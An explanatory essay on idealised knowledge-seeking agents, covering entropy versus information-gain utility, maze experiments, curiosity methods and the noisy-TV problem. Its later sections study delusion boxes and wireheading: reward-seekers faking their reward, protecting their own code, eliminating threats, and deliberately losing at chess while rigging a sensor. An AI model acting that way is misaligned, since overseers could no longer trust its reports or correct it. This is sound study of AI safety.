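Orseau's agent is Bayesian, meaning it holds its beliefs as probabilities and revises them by a fixed rule when it gets new evidence. Many other idealised agents share this design, which Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) set out in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*.

The agent starts with a list of hypotheses about its environment. Each hypothesis, written ν, gives a probability ν(e) to every observation e that could follow the agent's next action. The agent also gives each hypothesis a weight w(ν), which is its probability that ν is true. To predict what will happen, it averages the hypotheses by weight:

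ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) × ν(e)

Here Σ means "add up over all the hypotheses", and ξ(e) is the probability the agent gives to e. After observing e, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by ν(e)/ξ(e). The weight doubles if ν(e) is twice ξ(e), and it drops to zero and stays there if the hypothesis ruled e out.

To choose an action, the agent considers the possible futures, including how its own weights would change, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. AIXI is a reward-maximising agent of this kind that considers every computable environment. It gives each one a weight of 2 to the power −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, so simpler environments get more weight.

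Changing only the utility function turns such an agent into a knowledge-seeker. In the software that accompanies *AIXIjs* (2017), a longer account of the same research, this change is a single line of code. Wyeth and Hutter's extension of AIXI to other utility functions includes knowledge-seeking agents as one case. The same learning and planning methods work for either goal, which is good evidence that knowledge can be a terminal goal, at least for an idealised agent.

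### Two ways to score knowledge

Both standard definitions use entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Entropy is the sum of each outcome's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign changed. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0.

Orseau's entropy-seeking agent gets its utility from surprise:

u(e) = −log₂ ξ(e)

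An observation to which the agent gave a probability of 1/2 is worth 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 is worth 10. The utility the agent expects from an action is the entropy of its own predictions, −Σ ξ(e) log₂ ξ(e), where the sum this time is over the possible observations. The agent therefore prefers actions whose results it is least able to predict.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, defined an information-seeking agent that gets its utility from becoming less uncertain about which hypothesis is true:

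u(e) = Ent(w) − Ent(w|e)

Ent(w) is the entropy of the weights before the observation, −Σ w(ν) log₂ w(ν), and Ent(w|e) is their entropy afterwards. The difference is the information gain. Its expected value turns out to be

Σ w(ν) × KL(ν‖ξ)

where KL(ν‖ξ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predictions of ν are from the agent's average prediction. To calculate it, multiply ν(e) by log₂(ν(e)/ξ(e)) for each possible observation and add up the results. An experiment is worth doing, on this definition, if the hypotheses disagree about how it will come out.

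The expected surprise of an observation equals its expected information gain plus its noise. The noise is the uncertainty about the result that would remain, on average, if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. The entropy-seeker values both, while the information-seeker values only the information gain. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that the two definitions coincide if every hypothesis is deterministic, because there is then no noise.

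### An example with two coins

Suppose the agent can flip either of two coins. It knows that one is fair. The other lands heads either 90 or 10 per cent of the time, and the agent considers both equally likely.

Each flip of the fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit but an information gain of zero, because the agent already knows everything about the coin except how the next flip will land.

The biased coin also has an entropy of 1 bit on its first flip, since heads and tails look equally likely. If it lands heads, the weights move from 50:50 to 90:10. Their entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so the agent gains 0.53 bits. Tails would give the same gain. After one head, the agent expects another with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A second head would move the weights to about 99:1, a gain of 0.37 bits, while a tail would return them to 50:50, a loss of 0.53 bits. The expected gain from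 the second flip is therefore 0.82 × 0.37 − 0.18 × 0.53, or about 0.21 bits.

| Flip | Expected surprise (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) | Noise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, every flip | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Biased coin, first flip | 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Biased coin, second flip | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Biased coin, third flip | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

At first, the entropy-seeker is indifferent between the coins. But once it has flipped the biased coin, another flip of that coin has only 0.68 bits of entropy, while a flip of the fair coin still has 1. So it flips the fair coin forever, and never gets beyond 90 per cent confidence about which way the biased coin leans.

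The information-seeker ignores the fair coin and keeps flipping the biased one until something else offers a larger expected information gain.

### What researchers have proved

Orseau and colleagues proved that the information-seeking agent does not count noise as information, learns to predict the results of actions it does not take, and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. Avoiding traps makes sense given its goal, because an agent stuck somewhere with nothing to learn would miss everything it could have learned elsewhere.

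The result about untaken actions distinguishes the information-seeker from AIXI. A reward-maximiser stops exploring when it expects further exploration to lose it more reward than it gains, so it may never discover what it has missed. In one simulation by Aslanides and colleagues, a reward-maximising agent explored much of a maze, then settled beside a mediocre source of reward and never found a better one.

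*AIXIjs* describes a more extreme case, in which a reward-maximising agent starts with a strong belief that all the neighbouring squares are traps, where it would lose 5 points per step for ever. It loses only 1 point per step by standing still, so it never moves and never finds out that it is wrong. An information-seeking agent in the same position would move, because it would learn nothing by standing still.

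In MIRI's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau gave another reason for preferring knowledge. He said that an agent cannot fake knowledge as it can fake reward, even with a delusion box, a device that would let it rewrite its own observations.

The definitions still need care. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that the entropy-seeking agent can go wrong even without noise to distract it. Some programs on AIXI's list stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than 1.

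Their example has two equally likely hypotheses and two actions, A and B. After action A, the world ends with probability 0.9. If it survives, the agent sees a 0 under one hypothesis and a 1 under the other, so it learns which is true. After action B, the world ends with probability 0.5. If it survives, the agent sees a 0 under both hypotheses, so it learns nothing.

If the agent leaves the end of the world out of its calculation, it gives each of action A's two results a probability of 0.05. The expected surprise is −2 × 0.05 × log₂ 0.05, or about 0.43 bits. Action B has one result with a probability of 0.5, which gives −0.5 × log₂ 0.5, or 0.5 bits, so the agent prefers B even though it would learn nothing from it.

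The remedy is to normalise the probabilities by scaling them up so that they add to 1. Action A then scores 1 bit and action B scores zero.

Leike and Hutter also examined whether a computer could run these agents. When the list includes every computable environment, no program can work out the best action and then stop. But for any margin of error, there is a program that keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on an action within that margin of the best. Because nobody could tell when the program had settled, this defines the goal precisely but is not a practical design.

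### Knowledge-seekers in a maze

Aslanides and colleagues tested approximate versions of the agents in small simulated mazes. In the main experiments, the maze was a 10-by-10 grid with one dispenser, which gave a reward of 100 points three times out of four when an agent stood on it. An agent could sense which neighbouring squares were walls but could not tell a dispenser from an empty square until it received a reward there. It planned only six steps ahead.

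The experiments also included a second agent that Orseau defined in 2011, the "Square" agent. It also seeks surprise, but its utility, −ξ(e), cannot exceed zero, while the original entropy-seeker's utility has no upper limit.

In one test, *AIXIjs* placed a noisy square beside the starting point of a maze. The square produced random observations from such a large set that each was less likely than anything the agent expected to find by exploring. Both surprise-seeking agents stopped exploring to watch the square, while the information-seeking agent ignored it and explored the maze.

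A second test, without added noise, compared two sets of starting beliefs. In the first, the agent knew the map and that there was exactly one dispenser, but not where it was. In the second, it had to learn about each square separately. The table gives the average percentage of reachable squares that each agent had visited after 200 steps, over 50 runs, with the standard deviation (a measure of how much the runs varied).

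| Agent | Knew the map | Learned each square separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Square | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Entropy-seeking | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

An agent that knew the map had nothing left to learn once it found the dispenser. From then on, every action was worth zero to the information-seeker, so it wandered at random. The other two agents stayed on the dispenser because its irregular rewards were the only unpredictable thing left in the maze.

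When the agents had to learn about each square, finding the dispenser answered only one of many questions. The information-seeker walked past the reward and kept exploring. *AIXIjs* suggests that the entropy-seeker did worst because the planning method requires a value for the largest possible utility, and the entropy-seeker's utility has no maximum.

These results fit the theory, but they come from a single maze and a planner that behaved strangely in one respect. The entropy-seeking and Square agents collected more reward than the agent designed to maximise it. This was partly luck, because the only source of noise was also the only source of reward, but that doesn't explain why the reward-maximiser did so badly with the same starting beliefs. *AIXIjs* considers a software bug and a quirk of the planner, finds both implausible, and leaves the question open.

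### Can the agent run out of things to learn?

The information-seeker's random wandering illustrates a general limit. Write H₀ for the entropy of the agent's starting weights, H₁ for their entropy after one observation, and so on. After n observations, the total information gain is

(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (Hₙ₋₁ − Hₙ) = H₀ − Hₙ

All the terms in the middle cancel. Entropy cannot be negative, so the total can never exceed H₀, the agent's initial uncertainty.

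For the biased coin, H₀ is 1 bit. The agent expects to gain 0.53 bits from the first flip, 0.21 from the second and 0.12 from the third, which leaves about 0.14 bits for all later flips combined. An agent with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses starts with 10 bits of uncertainty, so it could average a gain of 0.01 bits per step for at most 1,000 steps.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) uses this limit to prove that, for an agent that explores to gain information, the probability of exploring falls to zero. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) uses it similarly for an agent that explores by letting a human mentor take control. In both cases the designers want knowledge as a means, and they benefit from exploration eventually dying out.

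BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore designed, normally maximises reward, but it seeks information for a while whenever the amount it could gain exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls over time, yet these bursts of exploration still take up a shrinking share of the agent's time. Someone who watched only one burst could easily mistake knowledge for its terminal goal.

Running out of things to learn is a more serious problem for an agent whose terminal goal is knowledge. Information gain rewards learning but not thinking about what one already knows, so Aristotle's ideal thinker, who has found the truth and enjoys contemplating it, would receive no reward.

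The limit applies only if the agent's initial uncertainty is finite. Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads could be any number between 0 and 1. The agent would need infinitely many bits to know this number exactly, so it could keep learning forever. But progress becomes very slow, because each further bit roughly quadruples the total number of flips needed. AIXI's starting weights also have infinite entropy. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that the designer must either discount later gains or choose starting weights with finite entropy to guarantee that the agent's expected utility is finite over an unlimited future.

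### Compression progress and the noisy television

Schmidhuber began working on artificial curiosity around 1990 and developed a measure that he later called compression progress. The learner keeps a record of its observations and a program that compresses it. Whenever the program improves, the learner receives a reward equal to the number of bits the improvement saves.

Suppose ten years of tide measurements take up a million bits. If the learner discovers how the tides follow the moon, it might be able to store the rule and the remaining irregularities in 200,000 bits, earning a reward of 800,000. The learner earns nothing for pure noise, because no program can reliably shorten it, or for a pattern it has already mastered.

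*AIXIjs* describes compression progress as closely related to the entropy-seeking agent, since both measure utility in bits. But compression progress treats noise more like the information-seeking agent does.

Compression progress also has an advantage over both as a measure of discovery, because it rewards finding new patterns in old observations. Real thinkers often learn this way, as Johannes Kepler did when he found his laws of planetary motion in measurements that Tycho Brahe had already made. An ideal Bayesian agent can learn only from new observations, because it immediately works out everything that follows from its evidence. But the reward for compression progress depends on how poor the program was to begin with, so a slow learner can earn many small rewards for a pattern that a better learner would have included from the start.

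Practical systems cannot keep a weight for every possible environment. Many curious learning systems instead use a proxy, in which a neural network predicts the next observation and the system gets a reward when the prediction is wrong. This works well when errors mean that the system has found something new. But if the system comes across a television showing static, its predictions will always be wrong, and it may stay there watching. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

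In 2017, Deepak Pathak and colleagues reduced a curious system's attraction to random noise by making it predict only the features of a scene that helped it infer its own last action. Such a system can ignore leaves moving in the wind, but it remains vulnerable if it can change the channel on a television that shows random pictures, because the picture then depends on its actions. When Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television with a remote control into a simulated maze in 2018, the system took much longer to learn to reach the goal.

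Burda and others also trained one network to predict how a second, fixed network would respond to the current observation. This response is not random, so the first network can in principle learn to predict it exactly. But a screen that keeps producing unfamiliar images could still keep the agent watching.

Other methods approximate information gain more directly. In 2016, Rein Houthooft and colleagues rewarded a system for observations that changed its beliefs about the settings of its own predictive model. In 2019, Pathak, Dhiraj Gandhi and Abhinav Gupta trained several networks to make the same prediction and rewarded the system for finding situations in which they disagreed. After seeing enough static, all the networks learn to predict the same average grey, and the reward disappears. The ideal information-seeker ignores the fair coin for the same reason. Disagreement is less reliable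 in practice, because networks can agree and all be wrong, or disagree only because they have not trained long enough.

### What the formulas leave out

The proofs assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. If none is, the agent can score well by becoming certain of something false. Suppose the agent assumes that the coin lands heads either 90 or 10 per cent of the time, but the coin is fair and lands heads 54 times in 100 flips. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 90 per cent hypothesis by 9, and each tail divides them by 9. With eight more heads than tails, the odds are 9⁸ to 1, or about 43 million to 1. The agent has gained almost the full bit by becoming almost certain of a hypothesis that anyone who looked at the results would reject.

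A longer list of hypotheses is more likely to include the true one, which is why AIXI includes every computable environment. But information gain still measures how sure the agent has become, so it rewards the agent for finding the truth only if the truth is on the list.

Counting bits also ignores how important a fact is. If every ten-digit telephone number is equally likely, learning someone's number provides about 33 bits, while learning which of two equally likely theories of the tides is true provides only 1. The agent might still study the tides first if the right theory would help it learn other things, but it would then want the theory as a means. If there were nothing else to learn afterwards, it would choose a telephone directory over the theory.

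The information-seeker acquires part of what people mean by understanding, because it learns to predict the results of actions it has not taken, as a good mechanic can. But two hypotheses can offer different explanations and still make the same predictions for a long time.

*AIXIjs* gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No observation before Tuesday can distinguish this from the ordinary view that emeralds stay green. AIXI would favour the ordinary view because a shorter program can express it, but this preference for simple explanations comes from its starting weights. The agent gets no utility for finding a simple explanation or for understanding why emeralds are green.

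The starting weights and the list of hypotheses also determine how much there is to know. In the maze experiments, the information-seeker treated the same maze as finished or unfinished depending on what its designers told it in advance. *AIXIjs* reports Orseau's view that knowledge is an objective quantity once someone has chosen the hypotheses and their weights, but that choice can determine whether a coin flip counts as knowledge or noise.

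Suppose the designer replaces the hypothesis that the first coin is fair with a separate hypothesis for every possible sequence of its next 1,000 results, all equally likely. The agent's predictions for those flips stay the same, but it now starts with 1,000 bits of uncertainty about that coin, and each flip removes one. The information-seeker would prefer this coin to the biased one and would flip it 1,000 times.

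## Would a knowledge-seeking agent deceive or destroy itself?

A designer who has written a formula for knowledge still has to ask how an agent would score well on it. Bostrom's hedonist scored well on its own goal by switching on its own pleasure. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau looked for similar shortcuts in agents with four different goals and argued that only the knowledge-seeker would behave as its designers intended.

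### The delusion box

At each step, an agent with a delusion box acts on the world behind the box, which Ring and Orseau call the inner environment, and gives the box a program. The program can alter the observation that the inner environment produces, and the agent receives only the result. At first the box passes every observation on unchanged. The agent doesn't start out knowing that the box exists, but it can find out by exploring. The box stands for any way an agent might tamper with its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

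The four agents learn and plan as AIXI does and differ only in what they want. The reward-seeking agent wants a high reward, which arrives as part of its observations, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It only has to be sure enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to this, and let r be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. If it tries to use the box, it expects at least P, because it gets 1 if the box is there and, at worst, nothing if it isn't. If it doesn't try, it expects at most Pr + (1 − P), which generously assumes perfect rewards in a world without a box. Trying is better when

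P > 1/(2 − r)

The agent will use the box once P exceeds two-thirds if r is 0.5, or about 0.91 if r is 0.9. These thresholds are upper limits, because the calculation makes the least favourable assumptions about using the box. An agent that expected 0.5 from honest work whether or not there was a box would try it once P exceeded one half.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. Suppose reaching the goal would take 10 steps of work, but 3 faked observations would look the same as reaching it. Working has an expected utility of at most 2⁻¹⁰, and using the box has at least P × 2⁻³, so the agent will use the box once P exceeds 2⁻⁷, or 1 in 128.

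A prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It programs the box to show something simple, such as an endless row of zeros, so that its predictions are always correct. This agent's goal is easy to mistake for knowledge. In his MIRI interview, Orseau warned against a similar confusion. An agent that aimed to be able to predict all its possible futures might jump into a trap where it would see the same thing whatever it did.

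The knowledge-seeking agent's utility is minus the total weight of the hypotheses that still fit its observations, so it tries to rule out as much of that weight as possible by some distant date. Suppose it is sure that there is a box but considers 1,024 inner environments equally likely. If it programs the box to show zeros, all 1,024 hypotheses predict zeros, so seeing them rules out nothing. Showing the digits of pi would also rule out nothing, because the agent wrote the program and every hypothesis predicts its output. If it leaves the box alone, each observation of the inner environment might rule out half of the remaining hypotheses, and ten such observations would leave only one.

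Ring and Orseau make the same point with weights. Faked observations cannot bring the total below the combined weight of all the hypotheses that include a box, but real observations can bring it down towards the weight of the one true hypothesis. That weight is much smaller because the true hypothesis has to describe the whole complicated world behind the box.

### How far the argument goes

Most of these results are informal. Ring and Orseau call them "statements", support them with "arguments", and give proofs only where they can.

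Ring and Orseau's statement about the knowledge-seeker concerns an agent that already knows exactly how its environment works. The agent still has something to seek because it uses this knowledge only to predict what it will observe, and it scores those observations by how many hypotheses they would rule out for a learner. It is rather like a teacher who knows the answers and picks the experiments that would teach a student most. Ring and Orseau expect an agent that is still learning to behave similarly, but they don't prove it.

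They also say only that the agent will not "consistently" use the box. The agent might well use the box occasionally, for example to find out how it works.

Like the other surprise-seeking agents, this one might watch a noisy television forever, and Orseau told MIRI that one could reasonably call this self-delusion. A delusion box that could toss coins would act as a noisy television, because the agent could not predict what its own program would show. The information-seeking agent ignores noise, so it would gain nothing from such a box either.

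### When the environment can rewrite the agent

In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau put the agent's program inside its environment. Both the agent and the environment can now change the agent's code, so the agent can in effect die. For comparison, they introduce a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at every step where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise.

They consider a simple case in which the reward-seeker's code can be only one of two programs, the original or a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets the box to show no reward. The box can fake the reward without hiding anything else the agent sees. The original program uses it to set the reward to 1, and if the simpleton replaces that program, the reward drops to 0. The agent therefore gets a reward of 1 exactly when its code is intact, which is the survival agent's utility function. If both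 agents know their environment, they will act the same way.

Ring and Orseau think that reward-seekers in the real world could end up like this under reasonable circumstances. They compare the agent to a human drug user, but point out that it can still reason and receive information about the world, which makes it better than an addict at protecting its supply of reward.

The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have a harder problem, because they have to replace what they see with something false but need to look at the world to avoid danger. The prediction-seeker also makes errors whenever it looks. Either agent might first find a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then turn on the box.

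The knowledge-seeker also protects its code, because it needs intact code to choose its actions intelligently, and Ring and Orseau expect the threat of death to make it "somewhat more timorous". But they argue that it does not turn into a survival agent, using the example of a simpler, related agent that gets a utility of 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. This agent must be intact to be surprised, but staying intact doesn't guarantee any surprises, so it would have to leave a sealed room where a survival agent could stay for as long as the room was safe.

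Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best suited to artificial general intelligence because it would do what its utility function describes. This would be a reason to favor the agent only if one wanted what the function describes.

### Forgetting things in order to learn them again

An agent that cannot fake new knowledge might still try to get credit twice for old knowledge. It could erase its memory of a discovery and then repeat the discovery. Or it could again assign probability to hypotheses it had ruled out, and then rule them out a second time.

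An agent can increase its utility by forgetting and relearning the same facts only if its utility function doesn't count the loss. An agent with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses gains 10 bits by finding the true one. If it then restores its original uncertainty, its entropy rises from 0 to 10 bits, which counts as an information gain of −10 bits. Relearning the truth brings the 10 bits back, so the cycle takes time but yields no net gain. But if the designer's program counts gains and ignores losses, or stops counting while the agent erases its memory, the agent can collect the same 10 bits any number of times.

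Whether the agent gains from erasing a fact also depends on which beliefs it uses to score the future. A planner that uses its present beliefs expects to gain nothing from rediscovering a fact it already knows, while one that uses the beliefs it will have after the erasure expects to gain 10 bits. Tomasik similarly distinguished agents that would wirehead from those that would not. The idealised knowledge-seekers avoid the temptation for a simpler reason. Their utility depends on the complete history of their actions and observations, and they cannot lose any of that history in the mathematical model.

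In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) studied agents that can lose their memories, but only when the environment tampers with them. They show that an environment can, for example, let an agent act for 100 steps, cut its memory back to the first 50, change the last remaining observation, and repeat this forever. The agent never notices, because each memory it is left with contains only actions it would have taken.

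A reliable clock makes tampering harder, since the agent can check that it has as many memories as there have been steps. To fool the agent, the environment then has to replace its memories with a false history of the right length, which requires predicting what the agent would have done. Orseau and Ring argue that reward-seekers and prediction-seekers can settle into predictable habits, so some environments can fool them infinitely often. They think no environment can fool a knowledge-seeker more than a finite number of times. If its actions were predictable, it would never try some experiments, and so would fail to distinguish some hypotheses that it is known to distinguish eventually. They admit a gap in this argument, because an environment might be able to disguise the past by some simple rule without predicting anything.

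None of this would stop an agent that wanted to forget, since it could break its own clock. Orseau and Ring do not ask whether an agent would want to forget, and the question seems open.

Some trained systems do get credit for relearning, but by accident. In *CURIOUS* (2018), an agent learned several skills, such as reaching for a cube and pushing it, and practised most where it was making the most progress. While it practised some skills, its neural network could lose another it had already mastered, a common problem called catastrophic forgetting. The measure of progress on the lost skill then rose, so the agent went back to it and repaired its own forgetting. This was useful, but the same problem is a nuisance for systems rewarded for prediction errors, because a familiar scene can seem new again once the predictor has forgotten it. *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome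 Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (2023) proposes dividing the environment into fragments and recalling what the system learned in each. None of these systems chose to forget, but a capable planner with the same reward and control over its own memory would have a motive to do so.

### Do other goals give the same protection?

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied to Ring and Orseau that agents can avoid self-delusion without having knowledge as their goal. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, he proposed that an agent first infer a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, then calculate utility from the state of the world as the model describes it. Hibbard notes that people do this too. He was confident that his dogs were resting happily in the kitchen, although he could neither see nor hear them. Because he cared about them, he wanted to avoid delusions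 that would stop him from knowing how they were.

One of his examples has a switch that the agent can observe directly. The switch stays on or off for four steps and then takes a new position at random. The agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts the switch's position one step ahead. If it watches the switch, it can be right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. If it uses a delusion box to control what it sees, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. The agent therefore leaves the box alone, even though knowledge is only a means to its goal.

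Hibbard gives examples but does not prove that all such agents avoid self-delusion. He also notes an exception in deterministic worlds, where an agent with a perfect model can predict everything without looking and so loses nothing by blinding itself. It gains nothing either, because its utility still depends on what is happening in the world.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, formalise the argument by dividing the state of the world into the setting of the delusion box and everything else. If the utility function depends only on everything else, the box's setting drops out of the expected utility calculation, and the agent has no incentive to change it. This condition is necessary because the agent's sensors are also part of the world. A utility function that scored the reward sensor's reading would still be a function of the state of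 the world, but it would give the agent an incentive to delude itself.

Everitt and Hutter also found a subtler form of self-deception in agents unsure of their own goal. Suppose an agent thinks there is a two-thirds chance that its designer scores a loss at chess as −1 and a one-third chance that the designer scores it as 1. A neutral position scores 0 either way. The agent could lose on purpose and rig its sensor to show a reward of 1. Its evidence would then fit only the second hypothesis, so it expects a utility of 1 from losing and prefers this to the neutral position.

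Their remedy is to allow only actions that the agent does not expect to shift its beliefs about the goal in a particular direction. Losing is then worth −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. In a small simulation, a reward-seeking agent always chose to delude itself, while the restricted agent had only honest actions available under most settings.

Agents with other goals can therefore resist the delusion box too. Orseau told MIRI that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial goal that nobody can fake, though he was not sure. His claim is more plausible if it is limited to utility functions that score only observations. Hibbard's agent needs its designer to specify what to look for, such as "John Smith is healthy", in a model the agent has not yet learned. That description might match nothing in the model, or match the wrong thing. A knowledge-seeker needs no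 such description, which helps a designer who doesn't know what the agent's world contains.

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, adds that his agents need an accurate model of the world, but that agents without one have more immediate problems than wireheading. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

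### Can exploring too much be fatal?

A knowledge-seeker might be more likely than most agents to try a self-destructive action to see what it does. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a theorem about this danger for reward-maximising agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal, meaning that in every computable environment they are certain to end up doing as well as any agent could from their position. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because an agent that has fallen into a pit can meet it by doing as well as possible in the pit.

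The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning a course of action whose value approaches the maximum because it brings almost perfect rewards from then on. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent that can do much in the real world can usually also harm itself. They note that mental hospitals treat even a pen as something people could use to harm themselves.

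The proof has two steps:

1. The agent must try everything. Suppose it has jumped off a cliff 20 times, survived, and decided never to jump again. Some computable environment matches everything it has seen so far but gives perfect rewards forever after the 21st jump. The agent would then be missing out on heaven, so it would not be optimal in that environment. The same reasoning applies to any other computable plan and any number of attempts, so the agent must try each plan infinitely often if it keeps getting the chance.
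2. If some plan has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.01, this is about 37 per cent after 100 attempts and 0.004 per cent after 1,000, and it goes on falling towards zero.

As a child, one of the three wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal.

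The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI because AIXI can give up on exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while a risky one gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, if that date ever comes. At the start, trying the risky action once is worth about 0.59, so the agent prefers it to the safe action. If the risky action gives 0 at step 100, the agent becomes about 99 per cent sure that it will never give 1. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent sticks to the safe action.

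### Fatal exploration and the avoidance of traps

The theorem seems to conflict with the proof by Orseau and colleagues that their information-seeking agent avoids inescapable traps. The two results seem especially hard to reconcile because two of the reward-maximisers that Cohen and colleagues discuss, BayesExp and Inq, explore by seeking information, and both end up destroyed or incapacitated.

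The two results are about different goals. The theorem depends on the possibility that one more attempt will bring perfect rewards forever, and an information-seeker doesn't care about rewards. If its initial uncertainty is finite, it also can't gain endless information from any environment. Each failed attempt makes the remaining hypotheses about the cliff less likely, so there is less to learn from jumping again. Leike and Hutter report that knowledge-seeking agents are strongly asymptotically optimal in deterministic computable environments, but for these agents optimal performance means gathering information, so the result doesn't require them to look for heaven.

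The agents BayesExp and Inq seek information in bursts of limited length. Within a burst, an agent has no reason to count what it could learn afterwards, so a fatal experiment can look better to it than to an agent that plans over its whole life.

Even so, the information-seeker avoids traps only because they would stop it from learning, and only if it sees them coming. Suppose there is a door with a 10 per cent chance of killing the agent and a 90 per cent chance of leading to 10 bits of information. The agent can safely learn another 50 bits elsewhere. Leaving aside what it would learn about the door itself, its options are:

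| Plan | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|
| Never open the door | 50 |
| Open the door first | 0.9 × 60 = 54 |
| Open the door last | 50 + 0.9 × 10 = 59 |

With enough time, the agent will put off the dangerous experiment until it has learned everything else, and then do it. If it had nothing left to learn, it would have no reason to either avoid or open a fatal door. In the maze experiments, the information-seeker then wandered at random, and an agent that does this near a fatal door for long enough will eventually go through it.

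Cohen and colleagues propose that an agent should leave exploration to a mentor, who could be a human. Their agent, Mentee, hands over control with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. They prove that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that its probability of asking for help falls to zero. This suits a reward-seeking agent, which can do well without learning about the things a cautious mentor avoids, but an agent with knowledge as its terminal goal would lose whatever it could have learned from them.

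## Would an agent with other goals come to value understanding for its own sake?

Most people who build a capable machine will want it to do something other than learn, such as cure diseases or make paperclips. The machine might still come to value knowledge for its own sake. The most common argument for this is that no mind could become very intelligent without a drive to learn.

### The argument from need

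In September 2000, someone using the name Zero Powers argued on the Extropians mailing list, which discussed future technology, that a superintelligence would spend its time granting human wishes only if it had almost no curiosity. But "a super-intelligence without curiosity would be impossible to engineer", Zero Powers wrote, because people would have to force-feed it everything it knew. In *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, Loosemore (2005) described an AI as an intellect on top of a motivational system that determines what gives it pleasure. He wrote that curiosity is the default motivation, and that without it the AI "just lies in the crib and dribbles".

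The argument has four steps:

1. A superintelligence has to know a great deal.
2. Nobody can supply all of this knowledge, so the machine has to investigate things for itself.
3. Only a mind that values knowledge for its own sake will investigate things for itself.
4. So every superintelligence values knowledge for its own sake.

Yudkowsky answered Zero Powers by rejecting the third step. He agreed that the machine would look for knowledge, but said it would do so to help it grant human wishes. He said it would need only goals and the ability to model reality, not a surge of pleasure whenever it saw a new solar system.

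*A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* makes the same reply by separating three things that people call curiosity. The first is the enjoyment of finding things out, which many people value for its own sake. The second is the drive to explore that evolution gave animals. The third is the behaviour of noticing a surprise and studying it until it makes sense. A capable machine probably needs the behaviour, but it doesn't follow that it would have the drive or the enjoyment. Similarly, a machine that has to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid walking in front of trucks even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't fetch coffee if it is wrecked.

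A commenter on the essay argues that even the behaviour is useful only in some circumstances. Plants do without it, and old animals explore less than young ones because they have less time left to use what they learn. A kitten has to play because nobody can copy an adult cat's skills into its brain, but a robot cat could start with a copy. A large fleet of robots might explore without any of them being curious. Each robot could act on a single theory until it succeeded or broke, while a shared model learned from all the results.

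### What a survey is worth

The If Anyone Builds It essay *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, replies that the argument from need offers a false choice between delighting in discovery and never investigating anything. An agent can instead calculate the value of information for the goals it already has.

Suppose an agent wants titanium and can dig only once. One of two sites holds 100 units, the other holds none, and either is equally likely to be the full one. If the agent picks a site at random, it expects 50 units. A perfect survey would guarantee it 100, so the survey is worth up to 50 units. Once the agent knows which site holds the titanium, further study of the two sites is worth nothing to it.

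Most surveys are sometimes wrong. The table shows what happens if each survey has an 80 per cent chance of pointing to the right site, independently of the others. The last column gives the average remaining entropy, which an information-seeking agent tries to reduce.

| Surveys before digging | Expected titanium (units) | Uncertainty left (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 1 |
| One | 80 | 0.72 |
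| Two | 80 | 0.54 |
| Three | 89.6 | 0.41 |
| One perfect survey | 100 | 0 |

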